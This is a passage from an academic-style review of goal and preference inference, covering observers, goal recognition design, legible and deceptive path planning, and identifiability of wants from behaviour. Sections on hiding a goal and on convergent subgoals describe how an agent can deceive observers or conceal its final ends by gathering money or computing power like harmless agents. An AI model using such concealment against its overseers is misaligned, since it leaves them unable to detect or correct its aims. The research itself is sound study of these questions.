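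The best policy in the corridor was to work for a few steps, look, and then either open the door or go back to work and look again later. In a second test, the two agents share a floor plan, and the observer sees the other agent only when there is a clear line of sight between them. The table compares average scores.

| Observer | Corridor | Floor plan |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees the other agent, at no cost | 223.1 | 104.6 |
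| Balances its own work and looking | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Only does its own work | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Only tries to recognise the goal | 68.1 | 53.3 |

Watching constantly without penalty would add only 17.8 points in the corridor and 1.8 on the floor plan, so an observer that looks rarely but at the right moments loses little. Both problems are small, however, and the solver could not handle versions with more than about 6,000 states.

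### Searching for an agent that is out of sight

An observer with limited sight also has to decide where to look. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* with an observer that can place a single monitor, which sends a signal if the agent passes.

The same choice arises on the earlier grid, where the agent starts at (0,0) and is bound for either A at (6,0) or C at (6,6). The two goals have equal priors, and the agent picks a shortest route at random. Every agent bound for A passes (1,0), but so do half of those bound for C, so a signal from a monitor there raises the probability of A only from 0.50 to 0.67. Only one in 132 agents bound for C passes (5,0), so a signal there raises the probability of A to 0.99, but it comes after five steps instead of one. At either square, the absence of a signal rules out A.

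Zhang and colleagues' method can use the absence of a sighting as evidence about an agent's goal. It keeps a probability for every combination of a goal and a position of the agent. At each step, it first predicts the agent's new position from how an agent with each goal would probably move. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, whether or not the observer saw anything. Summing over the positions gives the probability of each goal.

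To choose where to go, the observer tries to maximise the sum of the squared goal probabilities,

R = Σ b(g)²,

where b(g) is the current probability of goal g. With three equally likely goals, R is 0.33. It rises to 0.66 when the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and to 1 when the observer is certain. Like IGR in the previous section, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, here to estimate which move will raise R most over time. Zhang and colleagues also added a term to the reward for reducing uncertainty about the agent's position.

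They tested the method on grids with obstacles and three candidate goals. The observer could see five squares ahead and two to each side, unless an obstacle blocked its view. The agent followed the lowest-cost path on a cost map that the observer didn't have, so its route often looked inefficient. The table gives the share of 50 problems in which the true goal had a probability above 0.5 when the agent arrived. "Search and follow" finds the agent and then follows it, using a recogniser that ignores silences. "Greedy" uses the new probabilities but always moves towards the agent's most likely position.

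| Grid and starting distance | Random moves | Search and follow | Greedy | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10, 3 squares | 24% | 66% | 82% | 82% |
| 10 by 10, 5 squares | 12% | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| 10 by 10, 7 squares | 18% | 34% | 68% | 66% |
| 20 by 20, 3 squares | 28% | 54% | 80% | 86% |
| 20 by 20, 5 squares | 16% | 24% | 70% | 60% |
| 20 by 20, 10 squares | 12% | 16% | 60% | 30% |

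The evidence is stronger for the new probabilities than for tree search. When Zhang and colleagues gave both recognisers the same observations, the one that used silences did better in every setting. In the hardest setting, tree search succeeded half as often as the greedy rule, although they describe the two as comparable. On large grids it searched only four steps ahead on average, so it often had no sighting to aim for. Its advantage is that it would work in other domains, whereas the greedy rule assumes that getting closer to the agent helps.

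### Getting into position before the goal is clear

An observer that wants to stop the agent may run out of time if it waits for certainty. In *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022), Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues describe police who know that a terrorist will leave a city by bus, train or plane, but not which. If the patrol car waits at the police station until the terrorist's route is clear, it may be too far away to stop the escape.

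Their program immediately starts moving towards a state that is closest, on average, to all the goals that are still plausible. As the agent's actions rule goals out, the program looks for a landmark that all the remaining goals share and that it can remove before the agent needs it. For example, if every escape plan requires a call from a phone booth, the police can tap the booths. In tests in several domains, this stopped opponents more often than waiting to recognise the goal did.

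Observers can also create evidence. *Goal Recognition Design* (2020), a survey by Keren, Gal and Karpas, describes programs that question the agent, and others that provoke an opponent by changing something in the environment, then watch the response.

### Redesigning the environment

The survey's main subject is goal recognition design, which means changing the environment in advance so that agents reveal their goals sooner. The usual measure of an environment's success is worst-case distinctiveness, the most steps an optimal agent can take before revealing its goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it for two goals as the length of the longest sequence of actions that can begin plans for both. For more than two goals, it is the highest value for any pair.

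On the grid, the worst-case distinctiveness of A and C is six, because an agent can walk six steps east along row 0 and still be on a shortest route to either. Suppose the designer builds a wall between rows 0 and 1, with a single opening at column 0. An efficient agent bound for C must go north immediately, while one bound for A still goes east. The first step reveals the goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls to zero. The shortest routes are still 12 steps to C and 6 to A.

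The wall doesn't help if B, at (0,6), is also a candidate, because agents bound for B and C can share six steps north. A second wall between columns 0 and 1, running from row 2 upwards, forces an agent bound for C to turn east after one step. This reduces the worst case to one step without lengthening any shortest route. No design could reduce it to zero without lengthening a route, because there are three goals and only two efficient first steps.

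A low worst case is a strong guarantee, but a high one may rarely occur. On the original grid, an agent that picks a shortest route to C at random takes an average of 6/7 of a step east before turning north, while an agent bound for A takes all six steps east. With equal priors, the average across the two goals is about 3.4 steps. Designers who care about typical behaviour can use expected-case distinctiveness, which weights the goals by their prior probabilities.

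Keren and colleagues illustrate a practical design with an airport hall that leads to domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other. Passengers can walk up to four steps straight ahead before turning reveals which gates they want. A fountain just inside the entrance reduces this to zero by making them turn at once, without lengthening anyone's walk. If the cameras don't cover the whole hall, a passenger can still take one step unseen, so the designer needs a sensor as well as the fountain.

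Finding a good design is difficult because the designer has to evaluate each of the many possible combinations of changes. One method saves time by considering only changes that affect the plans responsible for the current worst case.

The basic measure also assumes that agents behave optimally, which people often don't. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) train a machine-learning model to predict the worst-case distinctiveness of an environment for a given type of behaviour, then use its predictions to adjust the environment step by step. In their experiments with human participants, the resulting environments made people's goals easier to recognise.

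### Making a goal easy to recognise

An agent that wants the observer to understand it can act legibly, by choosing actions that distinguish its goal from the alternatives. Sometimes this doesn't lengthen its route. If the candidate goals are A, B and C, an agent heading for C can begin a shortest route with either two steps east or one step east and one north. Under Masters and Sardina's cost formula, with equal priors and β = 1, the probability of C is 0.50 after two steps east and 0.79 after one east and one north.

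In other cases the agent has to take a longer route. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a rescue robot whose commander follows its position on a map that doesn't show obstacles. The robot needs to know how its route will look on the commander's map. It chooses a slower route over some obstacles because, on that map, the route leads away from the other rooms.

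Their program chooses a legible plan in four steps.

1. A planner produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal.
2. The program translates each plan into the observer's model, for example by leaving out actions that the observer would miss.
3. After each step of each plan, a goal recogniser estimates how probable the observer would consider each candidate goal.
4. The program averages how close these estimates come to certainty about the true goal, subtracts a penalty for the plan's length, and picks the plan with the highest result.

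Persiani and Hellström tested the program in nine planning domains, with four candidate goals in each problem. The table compares the chosen plan with the lowest-cost plan when the program considered 200 plans, applied no length penalty and assumed that the observer saw everything. A value of 1 means no change.

| Domain | Legibility | Plan length |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 |
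| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| Block stacking | 2.44 | 6.24 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| Network intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Making plans legible added little to their length in the campus domain, but in block stacking the program chose plans more than six times as long as necessary. Persiani and Hellström found that loops of repeated actions could keep raising the legibility score there. A teammate who can see the goal early but has to wait six times as long for the result is probably worse off.

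The penalty prevents such plans, but it also removes much of the benefit. Averaged over all the domains and observers they simulated, plans chosen from 200 without a penalty were 54% more legible and about twice as long. With a small penalty, they were 16% more legible and 36% longer. Choosing from only 50 plans without a penalty made them 31% more legible for the same extra length.

These scores come from the same recogniser that the program used to choose its plans, and no people judged the results. Persiani and Hellström do cite some human evidence, from experiments by Dragan and colleagues in which people had to act on a robot arm's predicted goal. Legible movements made the collaboration more fluent, and people preferred them to the most efficient ones.

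### Hiding a goal

The same calculations can help an agent hide its goal. Work on deceptive paths usually distinguishes two strategies, exaggeration and ambiguity. In exaggeration, the agent heads towards a false goal so that the observer mistakes it for the real one. An agent using ambiguity keeps several goals looking about equally likely for as long as it can. An agent may also hide how much it wants something to get a better bargain, which a later section covers.

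Masters and Sardina formalized deceptive path planning in 2017. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* that a step is deceptive if the observer then considers some other goal at least as likely as the true one. Every path has a last deceptive point, after which the observer always considers the true goal the most likely. The agent gains nothing from detours after that point, so it should go straight to its goal.

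On the original grid, an agent bound for C can go through A by taking six steps east and then six north. Under Masters and Sardina's formula, A and C tie until the agent leaves A, so A is the last deceptive point. The agent could not have delayed that point any further, because an earlier section showed that C leads at every square fewer than six steps from C. The deception adds no steps, since this is one of the shortest routes to C. Worst-case distinctiveness therefore also measures how long an agent can hide its goal while following a shortest route, and Keren and colleagues note that agents seeking privacy can use it for this purpose.

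Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, extend deception from movement to planning tasks in general, using landmarks and states that are close to several goals. Most methods still plan for one agent in an unchanging environment. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) is an attempt to overcome this limit.

### How a naive observer fails

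Masters and Vered call an observer naive if it always assumes keyhole recognition, in which the agent ignores the observer. Such an observer can become more confident in the wrong answer the longer it watches.

Suppose again that the candidates are A and C, with equal priors, and that the observer expects an agent to choose among shortest routes at random. After three steps east, the observer gives A a probability of 0.92, and after five, 0.99. If every agent bound for C knows this and goes by way of A, the steps east are equally likely under both goals. The correct probability of A is then still 0.50, so an observer who is 99% sure of A after five steps will be wrong half the time.

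The observer can correct this by including deception in the likelihoods. Suppose it thinks 30% of agents bound for C will deceive it in this way and the rest will choose at random. The chance that an agent bound for C starts with three steps east is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/11, or about 0.36, and the probability of A falls from 0.92 to 0.73. The correction is only as accurate as the 30% estimate, and the agent has a strong incentive to make that estimate wrong.

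Methods that learn rewards from behaviour can also be deceived. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) tested several inverse reinforcement learning algorithms on scenarios that mixed real agents with decoys. Once the setting for the amount of deception reached 0.4, every algorithm rated at least one decoy as more likely than the real agent.

An observer might instead look for behaviour that doesn't fit its model. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which defines deception as knowingly giving another agent a false belief, proposes this anomaly detection as a defence. It should work best against deception that wastes effort. An agent that goes to C by way of A wastes none, so its route looks normal for an efficient agent.

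Redesigning the environment can make honest agents' goals easy to recognise and force deceptive agents to take extra steps, but an agent willing to take those steps will be more convincing than before. With the wall in place, an agent bound for C that takes three steps east has to walk back to the opening, which adds six steps to its journey. A naive observer knows that this would be wasteful, so with β at 1 it gives A a probability of 0.998 instead of 0.50. Keren and colleagues make a similar point about the airport. A passenger willing to walk four extra steps can hide their destination despite the fountain by heading for the wrong gates first, so the designer would need a longer barrier.

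### Observers and agents that anticipate each other

How an agent should move depends on how the observer will interpret its movements, and the right interpretation depends on how the agent chooses to move. Game theory handles this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, as the driving models in the previous section do. *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to an attacker who wants to damage one of several targets and a defender who tries to identify the target in time to strengthen it. In a second version, the defender can also change the environment.

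Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, work out an equilibrium for a game of this kind with two possible targets. At each step the attacker moves, and the defender then permanently adds one unit of protection to either target. The attacker wants its true target to have as little protection as possible when it arrives. In their main example, on a 10 by 10 grid with obstacles, the prior probabilities are 0.6 for target 1 and 0.4 for target 2.

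On such a grid, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to protect target 1 whenever the attacker gets closer to that target than ever before, and to protect target 2 otherwise. Target 1 is 15 steps from the start, so an attacker bound for it has to get closer than ever before 15 times, whatever detours it takes. If target 1 is the true target, the defender will therefore always put 15 units on it, which is as many as the defender could guarantee if it had known the target from the start.

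If the attacker's true target is 2, it follows a fixed path that doesn't reveal the target at first. If its true target is 1, it starts along the same path and leaves it early with probability 1/3 or late with probability 2/3. Before the attacker moves, the chance that it is bound for target 1 and will turn late is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and the chance that it is bound for target 2 is also 0.4. So once the defender sees the attacker pass the early turning, the two targets are equally likely, and the defender learns nothing more until the late turning.

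Rostobaya and colleagues compared this defender with a naive one. The naive defender assumes that the attacker prefers short paths, and it always protects the target that seems more likely. The table shows the expected units of protection on the true target when each defender faces the equilibrium attacker.

| True target | Naive defender | Equilibrium defender |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 (probability 0.6) | 8.33 | 15 |
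| Target 2 (probability 0.4) | 15 | 6 |
| Average | 11.0 | 11.4 |

The naive defender does much worse when the attacker is bound for the likelier target but makes up most of the loss when the attacker is bound for the other. However, this attacker isn't trying to exploit a naive defender. When an attacker bound for target 1 turns late, the naive defender puts only 5 units on that target. An attacker who knew this would always turn late, which would lower the naive defender's average to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9, or less if the attacker also found a better path to target 2. The equilibrium defender's average can't fall below 11.4, whatever the attacker does.

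On grids without obstacles, the naive defender made the same choices as the equilibrium defender, so it did no worse. As Rostobaya and colleagues added obstacles, deception helped less on average, but its benefit varied more from grid to grid. Against the equilibrium defender, ambiguous paths worked better than exaggerated ones, though neither worked as well as the equilibrium attacker's strategy.

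This defender has to commit something at every step. Other defenders can choose when to act. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2025) study the choice between acting early on little evidence and waiting for more at the risk of running out of time, in *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications*. They compute equilibria with fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly works out its best response to how the other has behaved so far.

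### Learning from repeated deception

An observer that meets the same agent many times can learn how it deceives without solving a game. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on large grids with five candidate goals. The observer was a neural network trained on honest paths. In each of 400 journeys, it saw roughly the first half of the agent's path and guessed the destination. It then received the full path and the true destination and updated itself.

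A deceptive agent that used a fixed method to keep its goal ambiguous fooled the observer at first. The observer soon learned to associate the agent's path with its true goal, and by the last journey it recognised the goal early. A second agent changed its behaviour after each journey, using the probabilities that the observer had given to the goals. It also became less able to fool the observer, because it adapted to the observer from the previous journey, which had since learned more.

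Cao and colleagues' own agent tries to anticipate what the observer will learn. It too adapts after every journey, but after every two journeys it also adjusts the starting point for its next adaptations, based on how both it and the observer have been changing. Throughout the 400 journeys, the observer gave this agent's true goal a lower probability than it gave the other agents' true goals, though this agent's paths were slightly longer. In a further test, a pirate chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer rated most likely. The pirate caught all the agents more often as the observer gained experience, but it caught this one least often.

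The test favours the agent by telling it, after each journey, exactly how probable the observer considered each goal. A real deceiver would usually have to infer this from what the observer did. The test also helps the observer, which always learns the true destination. But the observer only learns from past journeys and never tries to predict how the agent will change next, so the results show how anticipation helps a deceiver against an observer that doesn't anticipate.

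## Final ends, beliefs and biases that behaviour leaves open

An agent can leave its purpose unclear without trying to mislead anyone. Someone who watches a neighbour buy a loaf of bread can recognise her goal correctly and still not know whether the bread is for her own lunch or for a sick friend, whether she knew that another shop sells it at half the price, or whether she had resolved that morning to give up bread. Seeing more such purchases often does little to settle these questions.

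### Final ends that share a subgoal

A woman is walking towards a cash machine. She wants the money either to buy a bicycle or to lend to her brother, and before she set out the observer considered these equally likely. Suppose nine in ten people who want the bicycle would fetch cash for it, but only six in ten who want to make the loan would, since the rest would use a bank transfer. As she gets closer, the observer can become almost certain that she is going to the machine. But she would take the same route in either case, so the odds of the bicycle over the loan can't rise above nine to six, which is a probability of 0.60.

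Money, energy, computing power and general knowledge are convergent subgoals, meaning that agents with many different final ends have reason to pursue them. Such subgoals could hide an agent's final ends for a long time. They are often easy to exchange for something else, so the form in which an agent acquires them reveals little. Pursuing them may also be most of the work, because an agent with an ambitious end might spend years learning, planning and gathering resources before doing anything that only that end would explain.

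Observers also see agents pursuing convergent subgoals more often than a list of possible subgoals would suggest. Suppose 91 of 100 agents are seeking money and the other nine are each seeking something that no other agent seeks. Only one of the ten subgoals is shared, but an observer who picks an agent at random has a 91% chance of finding it seeking money. An agent that wants to hide its end can exploit this by gathering money the same way agents with harmless ends do.

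Behaviour still gives some clues about final ends. Pursuing a subgoal is evidence against any end that it would damage, so a man who fells an old wood is probably not trying to protect the owls that live there. The version of the subgoal can also be a clue. If the woman asks the cash machine for small notes, she is more likely to be going to a market stall than to a car dealer. The steps an agent takes may have side effects that it would avoid if it had certain ends, and how it plans may hint at how ambitious it is.

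An agent's skill at getting something is probably a weak clue to whether it wants that thing for its own sake. The Arbital article *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* compares an agent that gathers resources to make paperclips with one that values the resources themselves. The paperclip maker already has to work through a long chain of subgoals, and one more target at the end should add little computation. If that is right, the two would gather resources about equally well.

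But their behaviour would eventually differ. At some point the paperclip maker has to turn its steel into paperclips, which a hoarder would never do, and the woman who wants a bicycle stops withdrawing money once she can afford one. We can only conjecture how close an agent can get to an arbitrary end by pursuing only widely shared subgoals. Getting close seems more plausible for ends that mostly require knowledge than for ends that need unusual materials from the start. Shared subgoals are most dangerous to an observer who could have stopped the agent early but can't once it has the resources. An observer who only has to predict the next few actions, like the IGR program in Craft World, may not need to know the final end.

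### Wanting something and believing it is available

An office worker goes out for lunch. The direct street leads to Café V, but she takes a longer one past Café N. N is closed today, so she eats at V. If she thought N was open, she was probably on her way there, but an observer who considers only where she ate will conclude that she prefers V.

Suppose the observer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to prefer either café. If she prefers N and believes it is open, she takes the longer street 95% of the time. Otherwise she has no particular reason to, and takes it 10% of the time. The observer then sees her take the longer street. If the observer thinks she was equally likely to know or not know about the closure, the probability that she prefers N is 0.84. If the observer gives only a one in ten chance that she thought N was open, the probability is 0.65. If the observer is sure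 that she knew about the closure, it stays at 0.50, and the detour is unexplained. So the common assumption that the agent shares the observer's beliefs about the world can remove most of the evidence about what she wants.

The observer therefore has to infer the goal g and the belief b together:

P(g, b | actions) ∝ P(actions | g, b) · P(g) · P(b).

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) extends this calculation over time. At each step the agent updates its belief from what it sees and acts on that belief, which changes the world, while the observer sums over the possible states of the world. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the earlier decision of whether to model beliefs, goals or other mental states in a given story, and for how many agents.

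Observations an agent makes along the way can help to separate its beliefs from its desires. In the test problems of *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), an agent walks among restaurants and learns whether each one is open when it comes into view. If the office worker turns back towards V as soon as she sees N's closed shutters, she was almost certainly heading for N, but if she walks past without slowing down, she may have taken that street just because she likes it.

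With several agents, the relevant belief is often about what another agent will do. For example, two kinds of agent might each have to choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both kinds get the same payoffs as each other, except when they defect against someone who cooperates.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind, cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Cautious agent, defecting | 2 | 1 |
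| Exploiter, defecting | 4 | 1 |

The exploiter does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. The cautious agent would rather cooperate with a cooperator, but defects if it thinks the other player is less than 50% likely to cooperate. Like Row in the first section's assurance game, it may give up the best outcome only because it is unsure of the other player.

Suppose half of all agents are exploiters and half are cautious, and half of the cautious ones defect because they expect the other agent to. If an agent defects, the probability that it is an exploiter rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A hundred further defections would leave it at 2/3 if the fearful agents stayed afraid, because they and the exploiters would both keep defecting. An observer who mistakes fear for greed may also defect in return, which gives the cautious agent good reason to stay afraid.

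The observer can tell the two apart by cooperating first, in full view, which removes the fear. A cautious agent will then cooperate (3 instead of 2) and an exploiter will defect (4 instead of 3). If the observer is itself a cautious agent, its average payoff is 1, since it gets 3 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. Defecting first would also give it 1, since both kinds would then defect. In this example, the observer can therefore find out what the other agent wants without lowering its own average payoff. If they are going to meet again, though, an exploiter may cooperate for a while to look trustworthy.

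### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

People's actions depend on more than their wants and beliefs, because people also procrastinate, overlook things and give in to temptation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolates this difficulty in what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". An observer with unlimited computing power has a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this easy version wide open.

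Christiano's reason is that the observer needs a model of the person's mistakes. A program that imitates a person's choices perfectly will also imitate their mistakes. To help the person do better, it must distinguish the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard, and it can't learn this just by predicting behaviour more accurately. Christiano expects a good account of human error to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

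*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. The observer knows the person's policy π completely and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

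Very different pairs satisfy this equation. Take a man who smokes every day and says that he wishes he could stop.

| How he plans | What he wants |
|---|---|
| Sensibly, except that he gives in to cravings | To be healthy |
| He follows a fixed routine, whatever he wants | Nothing |
| He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what he does at each moment |
| As the man in the first row would if his wants were reversed | To be unhealthy |

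All four descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, including what he says about wanting to stop. For any reward function, some planner would turn it into the man's actual policy. This ambiguity is worse than the usual kinds. Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching a fully rational agent in enough different environments. Neither point helps if the planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to a helper who acts on the person's behalf. Whatever the helper does, under at least one reward function the loss will be at least half of the largest loss possible under any reward function.

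Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the first row of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The second and third rows need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. The fourth is the first row's pair with both signs reversed, so it is about as complex as the first. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference.

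Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture the second half of the argument, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the others. They point out that a sensible account has to specify the exact size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for finding the right division.

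This half is open to a serious objection. If a planner pursuing a reward actually produces the man's behaviour, a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate that behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write down his policy would be to write down the sensible pair first. The same kind of argument as in this half would also cast doubt on physics. A physicist could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and add a law that does nothing, yet scientists still expect simplicity to lead them to the real laws.

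The objection weakens the conjecture but not the proved results. If the reversed pair is five bits longer than the sensible one, a standard simplicity prior makes it 32 times less likely, but a different programming language could easily add or remove five bits. It is also doubtful that people have a single reward function. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might have a dozen parts, and someone would still have to decide which are wants and which are errors.

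Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these, since they often agree about one another's wants and mistakes.

Evidence about an agent's internal reasoning could also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites. If someone could inspect her reasoning and saw that it depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, they would know she wanted the money, provided they could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were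 about his manner. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also distinguish the two motives, but only if we assume she acts sensibly on what she knows.

### When the ambiguity matters

An observer can predict familiar behaviour without separating planner from reward, but the separation matters more when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that economists and machine-learning researchers developed separately for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. It describes a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, and past behaviour gave little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do, so the researchers estimated what drivers wanted and simulated their choices under other tax rates.

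Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving, in which people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of error is good enough. Rawat and Rust describe an example that supports him, in which researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Christiano doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

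### Building particular biases into the model

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) infer preferences from behaviour while allowing for two kinds of error: false beliefs and inconsistency over time. They model the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 today (worth 100) to $110 tomorrow (worth 55). They also prefer $110 in 31 days (worth 3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth 3.23), but will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

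In the main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Suppose the donut shop is three steps from her start, the café is three steps further on, a donut is worth 10 and k is 1. At the start, the donut counts for 10/(1 + 3) = 2.5. Since she heads for the café, six steps away, its value divided by 7 must be more than 2.5, so the café must be worth more than 17.5. At the donut shop's door, the donut counts for its full 10 and the café for a quarter of its value. Since she goes in, the café must be worth less than 40. An observer with this model concludes that she values the café more than the donut, though she ate the donut.

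Alice is "naive" because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth, who has similar preferences but is "sophisticated", knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. The observer doesn't know which type of agent it is watching, so it applies Bayes' rule to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, type and random error.

A single path usually has several possible explanations. If Beth's longer route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. When an agent chose donuts in two episodes and the café in one, a model that allowed for inconsistency over time gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model that did not allow for it inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as random error.

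Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew the area and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The explanations that people rated highest were giving in to temptation for Alice's route and avoiding it for Beth's.
- They gave 71 other people no such background and asked them to write their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences were now more common explanations than temptation. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations of each path.
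- They showed 50 people the three episodes with two visits to the donut shop. Of these, 54% inferred a preference for the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

The last figure is close to the model's 59%, but it is also compatible with an even split. It shows that people don't simply count choices, but not that they infer a preference for the café despite the donuts. More importantly, the experiments judge the model's success only against human opinion. They are evidence that the model attributes preferences much as people do, but people could be wrong about Alice. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

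Their method is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because it starts with the assumptions they say an observer needs. It fixes a short list of possible errors in advance, gives discounting a particular mathematical form, and treats the undiscounted values as what Alice really wants. Someone else could say that she wants whatever she chooses at the door and that her earlier plan was the mistake, and an observer can't tell from her route which view is right.

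An observer can also assume the reward and infer the bias. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 agents in a small driving game, each with its own tendency to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and estimated these tendencies from 125 drives per agent. Their method recovered the tendency to ignore cones better than the tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is ten times as large, so the simulated drivers pay attention to parked cars despite the bias, and it rarely shows in their driving. The method used the true rewards and the same model of attention that had produced the behaviour, so the test doesn't show whether an observer could infer rewards and biases together.

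*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that knowing an agent's bias may not be enough to infer what the agent wants. In the paper's example, a woman can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home at any point before the benefits (0). With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so if she is naive she goes home.

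Another naive woman likes owning a membership (1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it (0). For her, too, buying is worth 1 at the start and exercising is worth −1 afterwards, so the two women behave identically, even in the probabilities of their occasional slips. But a friend who weighed their rewards without discounting would urge the first to exercise, raising her total from −1 to 13, and leave the second alone. Skalse and Abate show that such pairs exist in nearly every environment where all episodes end, however much behaviour the observer sees there.

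The observer can still learn more by changing the environment. If the gym offered a card that cost the same but never opened the door, the second woman would probably still buy it, but the first probably would not.

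## Why the value of a goal is harder to infer than the goal

An observer may know what an agent believes and how it plans, and be certain that the agent wants to reach C for its own sake, yet still have little idea how much the agent wants to be there. Most of the evidence for the goal came from the agent's route, and under the usual model of behaviour an agent takes the same routes to a goal whether it values the goal slightly or enormously.

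### How the value cancels

On the grid from earlier sections, each step reduces the agent's payoff by 1. Let V be the value of being at C, measured in steps.

1. An agent bound for C picks each route with a probability proportional to exp(β(V − cost)), so cheaper routes are more likely.
2. This expression equals exp(βV) × exp(−β × cost). Every route ends at C, so the factor exp(βV) is the same for all of them.
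3. To turn these weights into probabilities, the observer divides each one by their sum. The common factor is in both the weight and the sum, so it cancels.
4. What remains depends on the costs and on β, but not on V.

With β at 1, a given 12-step route is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a given 14-step route, whether the goal's value V is 20 or 2,000. The likelihoods in Bayes' rule therefore differ between candidate goals but not between values of the same goal, and watching the rest of the walk doesn't help infer the value.

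Value does affect the prior. Under the same model, an agent is more likely to choose a goal the more its value exceeds the number of steps needed to reach it. An observer who gives A and C equal priors therefore implicitly assumes that C is worth 6 more than A, because C is six steps further away. If an agent with β = 1 goes to A three times as often as to C, it still values C more, by 6 − ln 3, or about 4.9. This inference requires a record of past choices and gives only the difference between the two values.

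### Floors and ceilings

We can infer more about how much an agent values its goal from its decision to set out than from its route. Suppose for now that the agent never makes mistakes and could have stayed where it was without penalty. If it goes to C, V must be at least 12. If A was also available, C must be worth at least 6 more than A. Neither fact sets an upper limit on V, since an agent that valued C at a million would make the same trip.

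Tolls can narrow the range. The table measures them in steps as well.

| What the agent does | What it shows about the value of C |
|---|---|
| Goes to C when it could stay put | At least 12 |
| Goes to C when it could go to A | At least 6 more than A |
| Pays a toll of 5 on the way to C | At least 17 |
| Refuses a toll of 20 and stays put | At most 32 |

If the agent stays put after refusing, an observer who sees both tolls knows that C is worth between 17 and 32. If the agent goes to A instead, the observer learns from the refusal only that C is worth at most 26 more than A, and can't put an upper limit on C's value without knowing what A is worth.

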